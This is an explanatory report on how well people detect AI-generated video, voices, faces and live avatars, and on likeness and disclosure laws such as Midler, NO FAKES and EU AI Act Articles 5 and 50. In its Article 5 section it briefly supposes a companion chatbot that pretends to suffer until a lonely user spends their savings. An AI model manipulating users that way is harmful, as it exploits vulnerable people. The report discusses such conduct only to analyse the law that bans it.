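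LTX made these clips by continuing from the first frame of a real video. Students caught 45.4% of the fakes it made from a written description alone. Starting from a real frame also made fakes from another model, Wan 2.2, harder to catch (33.6% caught, against 52.1% from a description alone), but not those from a third, HunyuanVideo 1.5. This is worrying for digital replicas because someone who wants to imitate a particular person usually has a picture to start from.

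Newer or more commercial models were not always more convincing. Students recognized about three quarters of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6 as synthetic, but fewer than half of those from Google's Veo 3.1. The average detection rate therefore depends heavily on which generators the researchers picked.

The students also had less evidence than people normally would. The clips were silent, so nobody could notice a flat voice or lips that didn't match the words, and five seconds is too short for most speakers to say anything implausible. But the students knew they were looking for fakes and could replay each clip up to ten times, which few people do with a video on their phone.

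Software may detect fakes that people can't. Shykula and colleagues found that the LTX fakes that students couldn't recognise were among the easier ones for three of the detection programs they tested. Given one of these fakes and one real clip, those programs would rate the fake as more suspicious about 80% to 84% of the time. But across all the new videos, most programs did little better than chance. The researchers attribute much of this failure to training on older kinds of deepfake.

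Most people also see far fewer fakes than these students did. If one clip in 100 were fake and viewers answered as the students did, then out of 1,000 clips they would catch about five of the ten fakes and wrongly call about 238 real clips fake. Nearly every clip they called fake would be real. People who expected few fakes would presumably call fewer clips fake, but would also miss more fakes.

### Voices

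*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game to test 1,768 people on synthetic speech from 138 systems. Players heard one clip at a time, decided whether it was real and then saw the correct answer. They made 35,532 judgments in all. Müller also works at Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic speech.

The researchers compared the results with those of a 2021 version of the game, in which 472 people judged speech from 13 systems. The last column below shows what the 2026 results would have been if listeners had become more suspicious but kept their 2021 sensitivity.

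| | 2021 | 2026 | 2026 if only suspicion had grown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught | 72.9% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Real speech called fake | 27.3% | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| d′ | 1.21 | 0.92 | 1.21 |

Because listeners caught almost as many fakes as before, Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more distrustful of real speech but no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Listeners were more distrustful in the sense that they rejected more real clips, but it doesn't follow that they could detect synthesis as well as before. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have called more of everything fake, and so would have caught about 80% of the fakes. But they caught slightly fewer than before, so they were worse at telling these fakes from real speech.

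Listeners' overall readiness to answer "fake" changed much less. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the share of "fake" answers would have risen from about 50% to 54%. Listeners may simply have found the new fakes more lifelike. To keep catching as many of them, they would have had to answer "fake" on weaker signs of synthesis, and they would then have mistaken more real voices for fakes.

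The clips had also changed. The 13 systems in the first game all came from a 2019 collection, while the 138 in the second included many modern ones. At least some of the real clips were also new, because one of their three source collections did not appear until 2022. Müller and Choong cite research in which preconceptions about accents and background noise misled listeners, so a different set of real recordings could sound more or less fake to the same people. Playing the old clips to new listeners would show how much listeners have changed.

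The mix of clips may have mattered as well. Müller and Choong write that the game played a real clip half the time, but the overall accuracy they report (68.7%) is much closer to the accuracy on fakes than on real speech, which implies that nearly two thirds of the judgments were of fakes. Players saw the right answer after each clip, so they could have learned that most clips were fake and sensibly answered "fake" more often. We can't tell from the 2021 averages whether that game had the same imbalance.

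Both games also played convincing fakes more often than obvious ones. Under the game's formula, a system that listeners detect 60% of the time appears about four times as often as one they detect 90% of the time. This makes accuracy on fakes lower than it would be if every system appeared equally often.

Fake voices made with commercial services were the hardest to detect. Listeners caught 61.3% of them, compared with 75.4% of those from an older type of system. Assuming the same false-alarm rate for both, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.65 for the commercial voices and 1.05 for the older type. Accuracy rose slightly with practice, from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, though better players may also have been more likely to keep playing.

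A clone of a particular person's voice must sound like that person as well as sound human. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in 2025 that people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person in about 80% of cases. Listeners also sometimes mistake two different people's voices for the same person's. But a listener who considers only whether a voice is her daughter's will often be fooled by a clone, even if she could have detected something artificial by listening for it.

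### Faces

In a 2022 study using still images, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could not reliably tell synthetic faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as slightly more trustworthy. In 2023 Elizabeth Miller and colleagues found that people judged some AI-generated faces, particularly white ones, to be human more often than they did photographs of real people.

When people judge synthetic faces to be real more often than they judge real faces to be real, d′ falls below zero. People with a negative d′ are responding to a difference between the two sets of faces but misinterpreting it, whereas people who couldn't see any difference would have a d′ near zero. For example, they might take an average-looking face as a sign of a real photograph when such faces are more typical of the generator's output.

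In a 2024 meta-analysis, Alexander Diel and his co-authors pooled 56 papers on detecting deepfakes of all kinds, with 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong report that participants' average accuracy was 55.5%, and that they did best with audio, at 62%. For someone with no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", 55.5% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.28. The studies used older generators, so the analysis doesn't show how well people would do with today's.

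People did far better in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), where 1,664 participants tested between August 2025 and January 2026 averaged 85.2% accuracy. Each person judged ten photographs of real people and ten portraits made by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. The published averages imply that people caught about 85% of the AI portraits and called about 14% of the real photographs fake. That gives a d′ of about 2.1, so people could tell these pictures apart, and bias doesn't explain the high score.

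Differences in the pictures probably explain much of the contrast with earlier studies. The older experiments used faces made by generative adversarial networks, which researchers often trained only on photographs of faces. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 can draw almost anything, but their portraits may have had a recognisable style. Participants most often said they had relied on a painting-like look, texture or intuition. Among participants using phones, those who mentioned texture or a painting-like look were more accurate.

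Kim and Kim made the AI portraits by having each system describe a real photograph and then generate a portrait from that description. They used one portrait per photograph from each system. A fraudster can generate 50 and keep the most convincing one, so this procedure may understate how well portraits from these systems can deceive people.

The participants may also have had an advantage. They found the test through online communities and social media and received a score and a humorous title, which probably attracted people who expected to do well. They also practised on four pictures and learned whether they had judged each one correctly.

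Kim and Kim warn that the result doesn't show that people have become better at detecting fakes, because no earlier group judged the same pictures. The portraits also date from July 2025, and a newer generator without the painting-like look could lower accuracy again.

Accuracy varied greatly with age. Among people who took the test on a phone, it fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or roughly 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. The decline was less than half as steep on computers, perhaps because of their larger screens, but few older people used a computer. On phones, women scored about 8 points lower than men among people in their fifties and 16 points lower among those in their sixties, with no such gap among people under 50.

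Müller and Choong found no meaningful trend with age for voices, but their players were mostly young. Kim and Kim's analysis stopped at age 69, and the man in New Jersey was 76. Neither study provides much evidence about the older people whom fraudsters are often thought to target.

### A live video call

A live call tests a synthetic person in ways a recorded clip can't, because people can ask questions, interrupt, change the subject or ask their partner to wave, and the partner must respond in time. The best-known interactive test is the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a partner and decides whether it is a human or a machine.

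Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes avatars, reported in *Griffin* (October 2026) that its new model was the first to pass this test on live video. It said that 48% of people took Griffin for a real person after a one-minute call. Its earlier system had fooled about 2%. The neuroscientist Anil Seth condemned the product in *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (Nautilus, 2026).

According to DeepTech's *首个通过“视频图灵测试”的模型来了？* (2026), a report in Chinese, Tavus recruited 54 people through an outside research platform and told them they would spend a minute talking to another participant about what they were most looking forward to that year. After the call, they rated their partner on various qualities, and only the last question asked whether they had thought the partner might not be real. Twenty-six of the 54 said they had believed their partner was a person, compared with one of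 41 for the earlier system.

This setup has an advantage over most detection studies because nobody warned participants to look for a fake. Tavus had told them that their partner was human, so they were in much the same position as someone who joins an ordinary video call. But the last question may have made some of them doubt this for the first time, in which case more people took Griffin for a human during the call than the figure suggests.

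The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 61%. But even the lower end is far above the result for the earlier system. The test also involved only one minute of friendly small talk, which gives an avatar few chances to make a mistake.

The more serious problem is that nobody in the study talked to a real person, so although 52% of participants recognised Griffin as artificial, we don't know how many would have said the same about a human partner. If 5% would have, d′ is about 1.7, and people can tell the difference fairly well. If a third would have, d′ is only about 0.5, and they can barely tell.

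Earlier tests with text show that the second possibility is plausible. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants chatted for five minutes with a person or a machine. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people only 67% of the time. But they had been asked to decide which they were talking to, so they had more reason to be suspicious than Tavus' participants did. On video, people who expect a human partner would probably doubt a real one much less often.

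It is therefore too early to say that people can't tell Griffin from a human. Participants weren't choosing between a human and a machine, so the 50% mark has no special meaning in this kind of test. In Turing's original version, a harder test that Griffin hasn't yet taken, the judge talks to one of each and must pick the human, so a judge who sees no difference will be right half the time.

DeepTech's other results suggest where Griffin falls short. On a benchmark Nvidia built from real video calls, it scored 3.83 out of 5 for its behaviour in conversation, against 3.92 for humans. Its median response time was 1.9 seconds, about twice as long as a person's. Most of the participants who became suspicious did so within the first 20 seconds, perhaps because of such delays.

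Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they were right. Those who took Griffin for a person were 79% sure on average, and those who recognised it as artificial were 81% sure. If Griffin's callers are typical, a company that relied on its employees to report suspicious callers would therefore get no report from about half of those employees.

So far Tavus has given only a small group of testers access to a preview version. The company says it limited access because the qualities that make the conversation natural could also lead people to believe they are talking to a human.

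### Passing as human and trust in a known AI

Someone who mistakes an avatar for a particular person trusts it as they would trust that person. If a video call seems to come from a colleague, the viewer's trust depends on what they know about the colleague, and they may have no opinion about the reliability of AI. A successful deception is therefore weak evidence of how much the same viewer would trust a system that identified itself as an AI.

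Nightingale and Farid's participants found synthetic faces more trustworthy than real ones, but they were only rating pictures and did not have to act on any advice. People may judge a stranger's photograph differently from an adviser they know to be software.

Greater realism has had weak effects on trust in machines that people know to be artificial. The students in Carter's study trusted a realistic humanoid no more than a camera lens, and the synthetic voice in Cohn and colleagues' study did not significantly raise trust in the system. However, neither study used anything as lifelike as Griffin in conversation, so a larger effect is possible.

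People still respond to some humanlike cues when they know a machine is artificial. For example, filler words helped the chatbot that phoned Chinese truck drivers even when it disclosed that it was a chatbot. A very realistic avatar might likewise keep some of its influence after disclosing that it is artificial. Or people might find it more unsettling than a cartoon, because it looks like a person and they know it isn't one.

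Researchers could have the same avatar give two equal groups a mix of right and wrong advice, and tell only one group beforehand that it is an AI. A third group, also told the advice comes from an AI, would read the same advice as text. If the people who knew the avatar was an AI followed more of the wrong advice than the people who read the text, its human appearance would be causing over-trust even though they knew what it was.

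## Laws on the use of a person's face and voice

A company may want users to trust its assistant as they trust a famous actor. If it imitates the actor's appearance or voice instead of hiring them, it takes a legal risk in many countries. Most of the relevant laws were written to protect the income or dignity of people imitated in advertisements, films and photographs. Legislators and judges are now adapting these laws to digital replicas.

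### Six kinds of claim

| Legal route | Who can bring a case | Over what | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of publicity, mainly in US states | The person and, in many states, their heirs | Commercial use of their identity without consent | Damages, a share of the profits, an order to stop |
| Privacy and personality rights | The person, sometimes close relatives | Use of their face or voice without consent, often even if nobody profits | An order to stop, compensation, sometimes an apology |
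| Data protection | The person or a regulator | Processing recordings or pictures of them without a lawful basis | Erasure, compensation, fines |
| Copyright | The owner of the recording or film, often a company | Copying the recording or film | Damages, an order to stop |
| False endorsement | The person who seems to be endorsing a product | Misleading customers about that person's approval | Damages, an order to stop |
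| Criminal law | Public prosecutors | Mainly fraud and sexual images | Fines, prison |

Copyright is often the least useful law for a person who has been imitated, because it protects a recording but not the voice in it. Of the claims they can bring, only false endorsement depends on whether the public was likely to be misled, so an actor can win a publicity rights case even if everyone knew it was an imitation.

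### A sound-alike and three robots

The leading American case on voices, *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), arose from a car commercial. In 1985 the agency Young & Rubicam made 19 commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury, using hit songs of the 1970s, and tried to hire the original singers. According to Judge Noonan's opinion, Bette Midler's manager refused as soon as he heard the agency wanted her for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Some of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

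Several possible claims failed. The agency had a licence to use the song, and US copyright law allows a singer to imitate another's recording as closely as she can. California's statute on the commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness didn't apply, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's.

The federal appeals court nevertheless let Midler sue under California's common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. It limited its decision to sellers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. Noonan asked why the agency had tried to hire Midler if her voice was worth nothing to it. Intent is often hard to prove, but company officials conceded at the trial that Hedwig had been told to imitate Midler (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The appeals court later upheld a $400,000 award (*U.S. Circuit Court of appeals has upheld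 a $400,000 award*, New Castle News, 1991).

The same court soon extended this protection to imitation by a robot. A magazine advertisement for Samsung video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery, turning letters on what looked like the set of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. The caption read "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Vanna White, the show's hostess, had not agreed to the advertisement.

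In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin accepted that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under the California statute. But he held that the common law protects a celebrity's identity, however an advertiser evokes it. He reasoned that if the law listed the forbidden methods, advertisers would find a new one. As an example, he imagined a robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking with its tongue out. Together, these features would clearly identify Michael Jordan, though none would do so alone.

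White could also sue for false endorsement, although she had no evidence that anyone had been confused and the figure was plainly a robot. One reason was that other celebrities in the same ad series had been paid, so readers might have assumed she had been too. Judge Alarcon dissented on both points. He found no California decision that protected anything beyond a name or likeness.

The third case, *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.* (1997), involved robots that people could see in person. Host International had a licence from Paramount, which owned the sitcom *Cheers*, to open *Cheers* bars in airports. It put two animatronic figures in them, one fat and one dressed as a mailman. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played Norm and Cliff, sued. The trial judge compared the robots with the actors in court and found no similarity, except that one robot, like one of the actors, was heavier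 than the other. On appeal, Judge Fletcher and her colleagues also inspected the robots and concluded that a jury might disagree. Paramount owned the characters, but the actors had not given up the right to control commercial use of their own likenesses.

Wendt said that fans would tell him things like "Hey George, I just had a drink with you in Kansas City." The court counted this as evidence of confusion, but it seems weak. These fans were presumably joking, and the joke only works if both they and Wendt know that the robot wasn't him. Their remarks show that the robot reminded them of Wendt, but not that anyone thought he had endorsed the bar.

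Kozinski (1999) dissented when the court declined to rehear *Wendt v. Host International, Inc.*, objecting that nobody had mistaken any of these robots for the real person. He complained that a jury had awarded White $400,000 for a robot that looked nothing like her. But customers readily forgave Hugh Jackman's replica, which suggests that a company can profit from a famous person's identity without fooling anyone about who is speaking.

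Kozinski's objection on copyright is harder to answer. Paramount had the right to make new works with Norm and Cliff, but it is almost impossible to recreate a character without reminding viewers of the actor who played him. Under the court's rule, he argued, an actor who turned down a part in a spin-off could take the producers to trial if his replacement resembled him. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the actors could continue their suit, according to ABC News' *Norm and Cliff Fight Cheers Robots*.

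Copyright sometimes defeats a claim over a voice. In *Laws v. Sony Music Entertainment Inc.*, Judge Bybee held that the singer Debra Laws could not sue over a sample of her recording in a Jennifer Lopez song, because Sony had licensed the recording. The result looks odd beside *Midler*, where paying someone to imitate a singer was unlawful. A cloned voice that speaks new sentences is probably closer to *Midler*, since it produces a performance that the original speaker never recorded.

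### State laws on digital replicas

American states have since passed a growing number of laws that impose civil or criminal liability for AI imitations of real people, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 overview by the law firm Wiley Rein.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act took effect in July 2024. It protects everyone's voice and covers simulations that people can readily identify as a particular person's, so it applies to the kind of imitation that California's statute did not cover in *Midler*. The person can sue for damages, profits and an order to stop, and a record company can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The Act also applies to anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission.

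California has taken a different approach for living performers by regulating their contracts. Under AB 2602, in effect since January 2025, a clause allowing a digital replica is unenforceable if three conditions are all met: the replica would do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. A vague clause can therefore still bind an actor who had a lawyer, so the actor depends on the lawyer to notice it.

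Under AB 1836, anyone who uses a digital replica of a deceased personality in a film or sound recording without the consent of whoever controls the rights owes at least $10,000. The protection lasts for 70 years after death, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentaries.

New York has long allowed living people to sue over the use of their name, picture or voice in advertising or trade. It has protected deceased performers against some digital replicas since 2021, and in December 2025 it strengthened the requirement to get consent from their heirs or executors. A New York law on replica contracts, in effect since January 2025, resembles California's AB 2602.

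### Federal law and the NO FAKES bill

The United States has no general federal right to one's face or voice. Its main federal law on deepfakes of individuals, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, covers intimate images. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish these images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover other uses of a person's likeness, such as an avatar that uses an actor's face to sell insurance.

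The version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* reported in June would give everyone, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or appearance. The right could pass to heirs and would last for ten years after death, with extensions up to a limit of 70 years if the heirs kept using it.

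A living person could license the right but not sell it outright. A licence could last at most ten years and would have to be written and signed, with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. For a minor, the limit would be five years and a court would have to approve the licence. Contracts under a union agreement that covers replicas would be exempt from these rules. A replica already recorded under a licence could stay in use after the licence ended, which weakens the ten-year limit.

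The person imitated could claim either a fixed sum or their losses plus the imitator's profits, whichever was greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work for an individual violator, $25,000 for most companies, and up to $750,000 for a platform that made no good-faith effort to comply. It's unclear how a court would count "works" for a voice assistant that produces new speech for every user.

Two provisions matter particularly for AI assistants. Labelling a replica as AI or as unauthorised would not be a defence. A purely coincidental resemblance would excuse the company only if the person was not publicly recognised or their voice or likeness had no commercial value. The company therefore could not use the coincidence defence against a famous actor, but it would be liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that it was using an unauthorised replica.

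The bill would also replace some state laws on replicas in expressive works, such as films. It would preserve claims that existed on 2 January 2025, which should include those under the ELVIS Act and California's two laws. New York's December 2025 amendment came too late for that exception, so the bill might override part of it.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, though Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised concerns about free speech. On 30 September, Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), so it had not become law by that date.

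A bill blocked like this can still become law. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz himself sponsored, became law even though Senator Cory Booker had once blocked it in the same way, as the Senate Commerce Committee recorded in *Sen. Cruz's Bipartisan Effort to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake 'Revenge Porn'*.

### Two disputes over AI voices

The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. Their clients told them the recordings were for research or for testing scripts. The actors later sued the AI company Lovo, alleging that it was behind the purchases and was selling clones of their voices under invented names.

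In July 2025 a federal judge in New York allowed part of *Lehrman v. Lovo* to go ahead. He held that New York's law on the commercial use of a person's voice could cover an AI clone, and he let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. He dismissed the false-endorsement claim, essentially because the voices were the product Lovo was selling and not a sign of who endorsed it. He also dismissed the claim that the clones' new speech infringed copyright, because copyright in a recording doesn't prevent imitation of the sound. The ruling didn't decide whether the actors' allegations were true.

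The dispute over OpenAI's "Sky" voice never reached court. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could talk, and many listeners thought Sky, one of its voices, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice the system in September 2023, that she had declined, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Altman posted the word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

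OpenAI withdrew the voice but denied imitating Johansson. It said another actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice and had been cast before it approached Johansson. The Washington Post reported that documents and recordings supported this account, and the actress's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her. Researchers at Arizona State University compared the voices for NPR and found that Johansson's was more similar to Sky than those of 98% of about 600 actresses. However, their software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices as even more similar to Sky.

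Under *Midler*, OpenAI's intent would have mattered a great deal. The approach to Johansson and the post about the film resemble the evidence that helped Midler, because they suggest that the company valued the association with Johansson. But nobody appears to have told the actress it cast to imitate anyone, which weakens the case for intent. The actress also had an interest in the outcome, because if a star could veto every similar voice, people who naturally sound like the star would lose work.

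### Other countries

Denmark's government has proposed adding protection against deepfakes to copyright law. Its draft would forbid publicly sharing realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's appearance or voice without their consent. As Dennemeyer's *A new sense of self* explains, the protection would last for 50 years after the person's death. The person wouldn't have to be famous, as Midler was, and the imitation wouldn't have to be used to sell anything. The protection would also cover foreigners.

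The planned starting date of Denmark's proposed amendment on digitally generated imitations has slipped. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations*, a translation from October 2025, gives 31 March 2026. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described the amendment as a draft, with a planned start on 1 July. Even in force, the amendment would have limited reach, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that large platforms would only have to block illegal imitations for users in Denmark, so the same video could remain available elsewhere.

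The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to recordings and pictures of identifiable living people. A company that trains a voice model on someone's interviews needs a lawful basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's rights don't outweigh. If the company has no lawful basis, the person can demand erasure and compensation, and a regulator can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Countries can make exemptions for journalism and art.

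National personality rights can cover imitations more directly. In 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 for using in two videos an AI voice that sounded like Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German.

People in Britain have no general legal right to control the use of their face or voice. A celebrity can sue for "passing off" if customers are likely to think the celebrity approved a product, as Rihanna did successfully over a T-shirt sold by Topshop. In a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether the country needed a stronger right against digital replicas.

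Indian courts have moved faster, mostly through temporary orders. In 2023 the Delhi High Court barred several websites and unnamed defendants from exploiting the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase, including with AI. In 2024 the Bombay High Court granted the singer Arijit Singh similar protection against tools that could imitate his voice. These orders can get material removed quickly, but courts often grant them before hearing from the other side, so they are a weaker guide to what a full trial would decide.

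China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, prohibits using information technology to forge a person's likeness in a way that infringes their rights, and it extends the rules on likeness to voices. The Beijing Internet Court applied this to AI in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which gave recordings to a software company that used them to make a text-to-speech voice. The court held that the actor's right to their voice covers an AI voice if listeners can connect it with the actor through its timbre, intonation and way of speaking. It ordered an apology and awarded 250,000 yuan (about $35,000). It also decided that owning the copyright in the recordings did not give the media company the right to let others clone the voice.

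### One assistant in three legal systems

Suppose a company wants its assistant to sound like a well-known film actor, but the actor refuses. The company instead hires someone with a similar voice, pays her properly and trains the system only on her recordings. It never mentions the actor.

California's statute is unlikely to help the film actor, because the voice belongs to someone else. His best claim is under the common law. *Midler* covered only a professional singer, but *White* suggests that a court would protect an actor's identity too. Evidence that the company told the stand-in to imitate him would help his case, as would the earlier offer. He would probably lose if the company could show that it chose the voice without thinking of him.

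EU data protection law depends on whether a company processed a person's data, rather than on whether the result resembles that person. If the company never processed a recording of the film actor, it's hard to see which of his data it misused. He could argue that a voice people recognise as his is itself information about him, but this would be an ambitious claim. He would have a much better case if the company had trained the system on his films, even if it had then altered the voice until nobody recognised it.

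A Chinese court would probably first ask whether listeners recognise the film actor. This test could help him even if the company had not meant to imitate him. But the company in the Beijing case had used the voice actor's own recordings, so the judgment doesn't settle whether a naturally similar voice infringes anyone's rights.

| How the company made the voice | California common law | EU data protection | China's voice right |
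|---|---|---|---|
| Told a stand-in to sound like the film actor | Strong claim | Weak claim | Plausible claim |
| Chose a naturally similar voice without thinking of him | Weak claim | Weak claim | Uncertain |
| Trained on his films, then made the voice unrecognisable | Weak claim | Strong claim if there was no lawful basis | Weak claim |

Local details could change these predictions about the film actor's claims. In Germany, for instance, he might lose under data protection law but win under his personality right, as Lehmann did. A company that uses one voice for all its users has to satisfy the strictest of these legal systems or withdraw the voice in some countries.

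### Parody, news and free speech

Rights over a person's likeness can also restrict criticism of that person. A politician who could forbid every realistic imitation could block satire as well as fraud. American courts have therefore distinguished between using someone's identity to inform or entertain and using it to sell. In *Midler*, Judge Noonan wrote that "informative or cultural" uses are immune, but uses that merely exploit the person are not.

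Samsung argued that its robot was a parody. Goodwin replied that the joke was secondary to the message to buy Samsung's recorders, and said the difference between a parody and a knock-off was the difference between "fun and profit". That distinction makes sense for an advertisement whose main purpose is to sell something else, but it is too simple, since professional comedians also work for profit. The robots in the *Cheers* bars are a harder case. Kozinski compared them to a play and thought they deserved the First Amendment's full protection for free speech.

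The NO FAKES bill has exceptions for news, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody. It also lets documentaries and historical works use replicas, unless they create the false impression that the footage or recording is authentic. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Denmark's draft also exempts satire and parody, but not if the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests. A realistic joke video could therefore lose its protection under the draft because viewers might believe it.

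The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks the exceptions in NO FAKES won't be enough. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the privacy harms of AI replicas. The U.S. Senate text partly supports this concern. A platform that receives a valid complaint must remove the material as soon as is feasible to keep its protection from liability. The complainant can sign electronically, but to get the material restored, the person who posted it must sign on paper in front of a notary, declare a good-faith belief under penalty of perjury and agree to face a lawsuit in federal court. The platform must still wait at least 14 days before restoring it.

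A two-week wait may be as bad as a ban for a joke about this week's news. A complainant can also ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous poster. The bill penalises false complaints at $25,000 or more each, and treats failing to consider the exceptions in good faith as a false statement. These penalties should deter some abuse, but the person who posted the joke would have to go to court to benefit from them.

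These disputes matter little for most commercial assistants. A bank's talking avatar is neither news nor parody, so the bank would need consent from the person whose face or voice the avatar uses.

### Protection for the person who listens

Suppose a well-liked actor licenses her face and voice to a bank for an assistant that gives investment advice. She has a lawyer, and the contract describes every use. The bank has complied with the likeness laws, but its customers may still trust the assistant for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. The rules requiring specific contracts protect the actor from unwelcome uses of her replica, but they don't set a standard for how accurate the replica's advice must be.

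Nobody has a legal claim over a wholly invented face, because it doesn't imitate a real person. Strict likeness laws might encourage companies to use invented faces, which need no licence and which people often can't tell from photographs of real people. If so, companies would borrow celebrities' reputations less, but the laws wouldn't reduce the effects of humanlike design in general.

Likeness laws sometimes protect the audience as well as the person copied. For example, they can be used to remove an unauthorised replica of a doctor who appears to recommend a useless pill. But they are poorly suited to frauds like the one against Arup. Criminals ignore licensing requirements, and under NO FAKES any claim would belong to the executive whose face they copied, not to the company that lost the money. Even the executive might not have a claim, because the bill is aimed at replicas made available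 to the public, and the fraud took place on a private call.

False endorsement and passing off come closest to protecting users, because both depend on whether the public is likely to be misled. But the celebrity decides whether to sue, and one who has agreed to the endorsement has no claim. A customer who lost money by trusting a replica of the celebrity too much would have to rely on other law, such as consumer protection or financial advice rules.

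## Disclosure rules, and tests of whether disclosure works

The bank in the last example had its actor's consent, but its customers may still not realise that the woman on the screen is software. Disclosure laws require companies to tell them. Legislators also expect disclosure to change how much people trust a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list preventing overreliance on AI as one purpose of disclosure, and researchers can test whether disclosure has that effect.

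### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that build AI systems must design them to tell people, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. They must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic text, images, audio and video. An amendment gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, but didn't delay the duty to inform people. Organisations that use AI to make a deepfake must label it in a way people can see or hear without special tools. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

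A system doesn't have to identify itself as artificial if that is obvious, so its human likeness affects what its maker must do. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, lists a robotic voice and a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts as obvious cases. A natural-sounding voice or a photograph of a person makes the exception harder to use. The Commission would limit the exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and would not allow it for systems open to the general public if they might mislead children, elderly people or others.

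The Commission also interprets "deepfake" broadly. The Act's definition refers to content that resembles "existing persons", but the Commission thinks it is enough that the person could plausibly exist, and it explicitly includes realistic avatars. A company that avoids likeness laws by inventing a face may therefore still have to label it. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "existing" more literally and exclude invented faces. The labelling duty doesn't apply to people who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes, and obviously satirical or artistic works can use a less intrusive label.

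Article 5 of the EU AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some practices even when the system discloses that it is an AI. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It might cover a companion chatbot that pretends to be suffering until a lonely user spends all their savings, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a warm voice that slightly increases a shop's coat sales.

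### American states

California's 2018 bot law, in force since July 2019, is much narrower. It forbids using a bot online to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are protected from liability under the law. Because the law requires intent to mislead, it doesn't help customers who fail to notice that they are talking to a machine. It also doesn't cover phone calls.

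Most of the newer laws concern companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve such laws by September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| Law | Which users the company must tell | When | In effect from |
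|---|---|---|---|
| New York, companion law | All users | At the start of a conversation, though at most once a day, and every three hours if it continues | November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | No fixed interval | January 2026 |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break | January 2026 |
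| Washington, HB 2225 | All users | At the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors | January 2027 |

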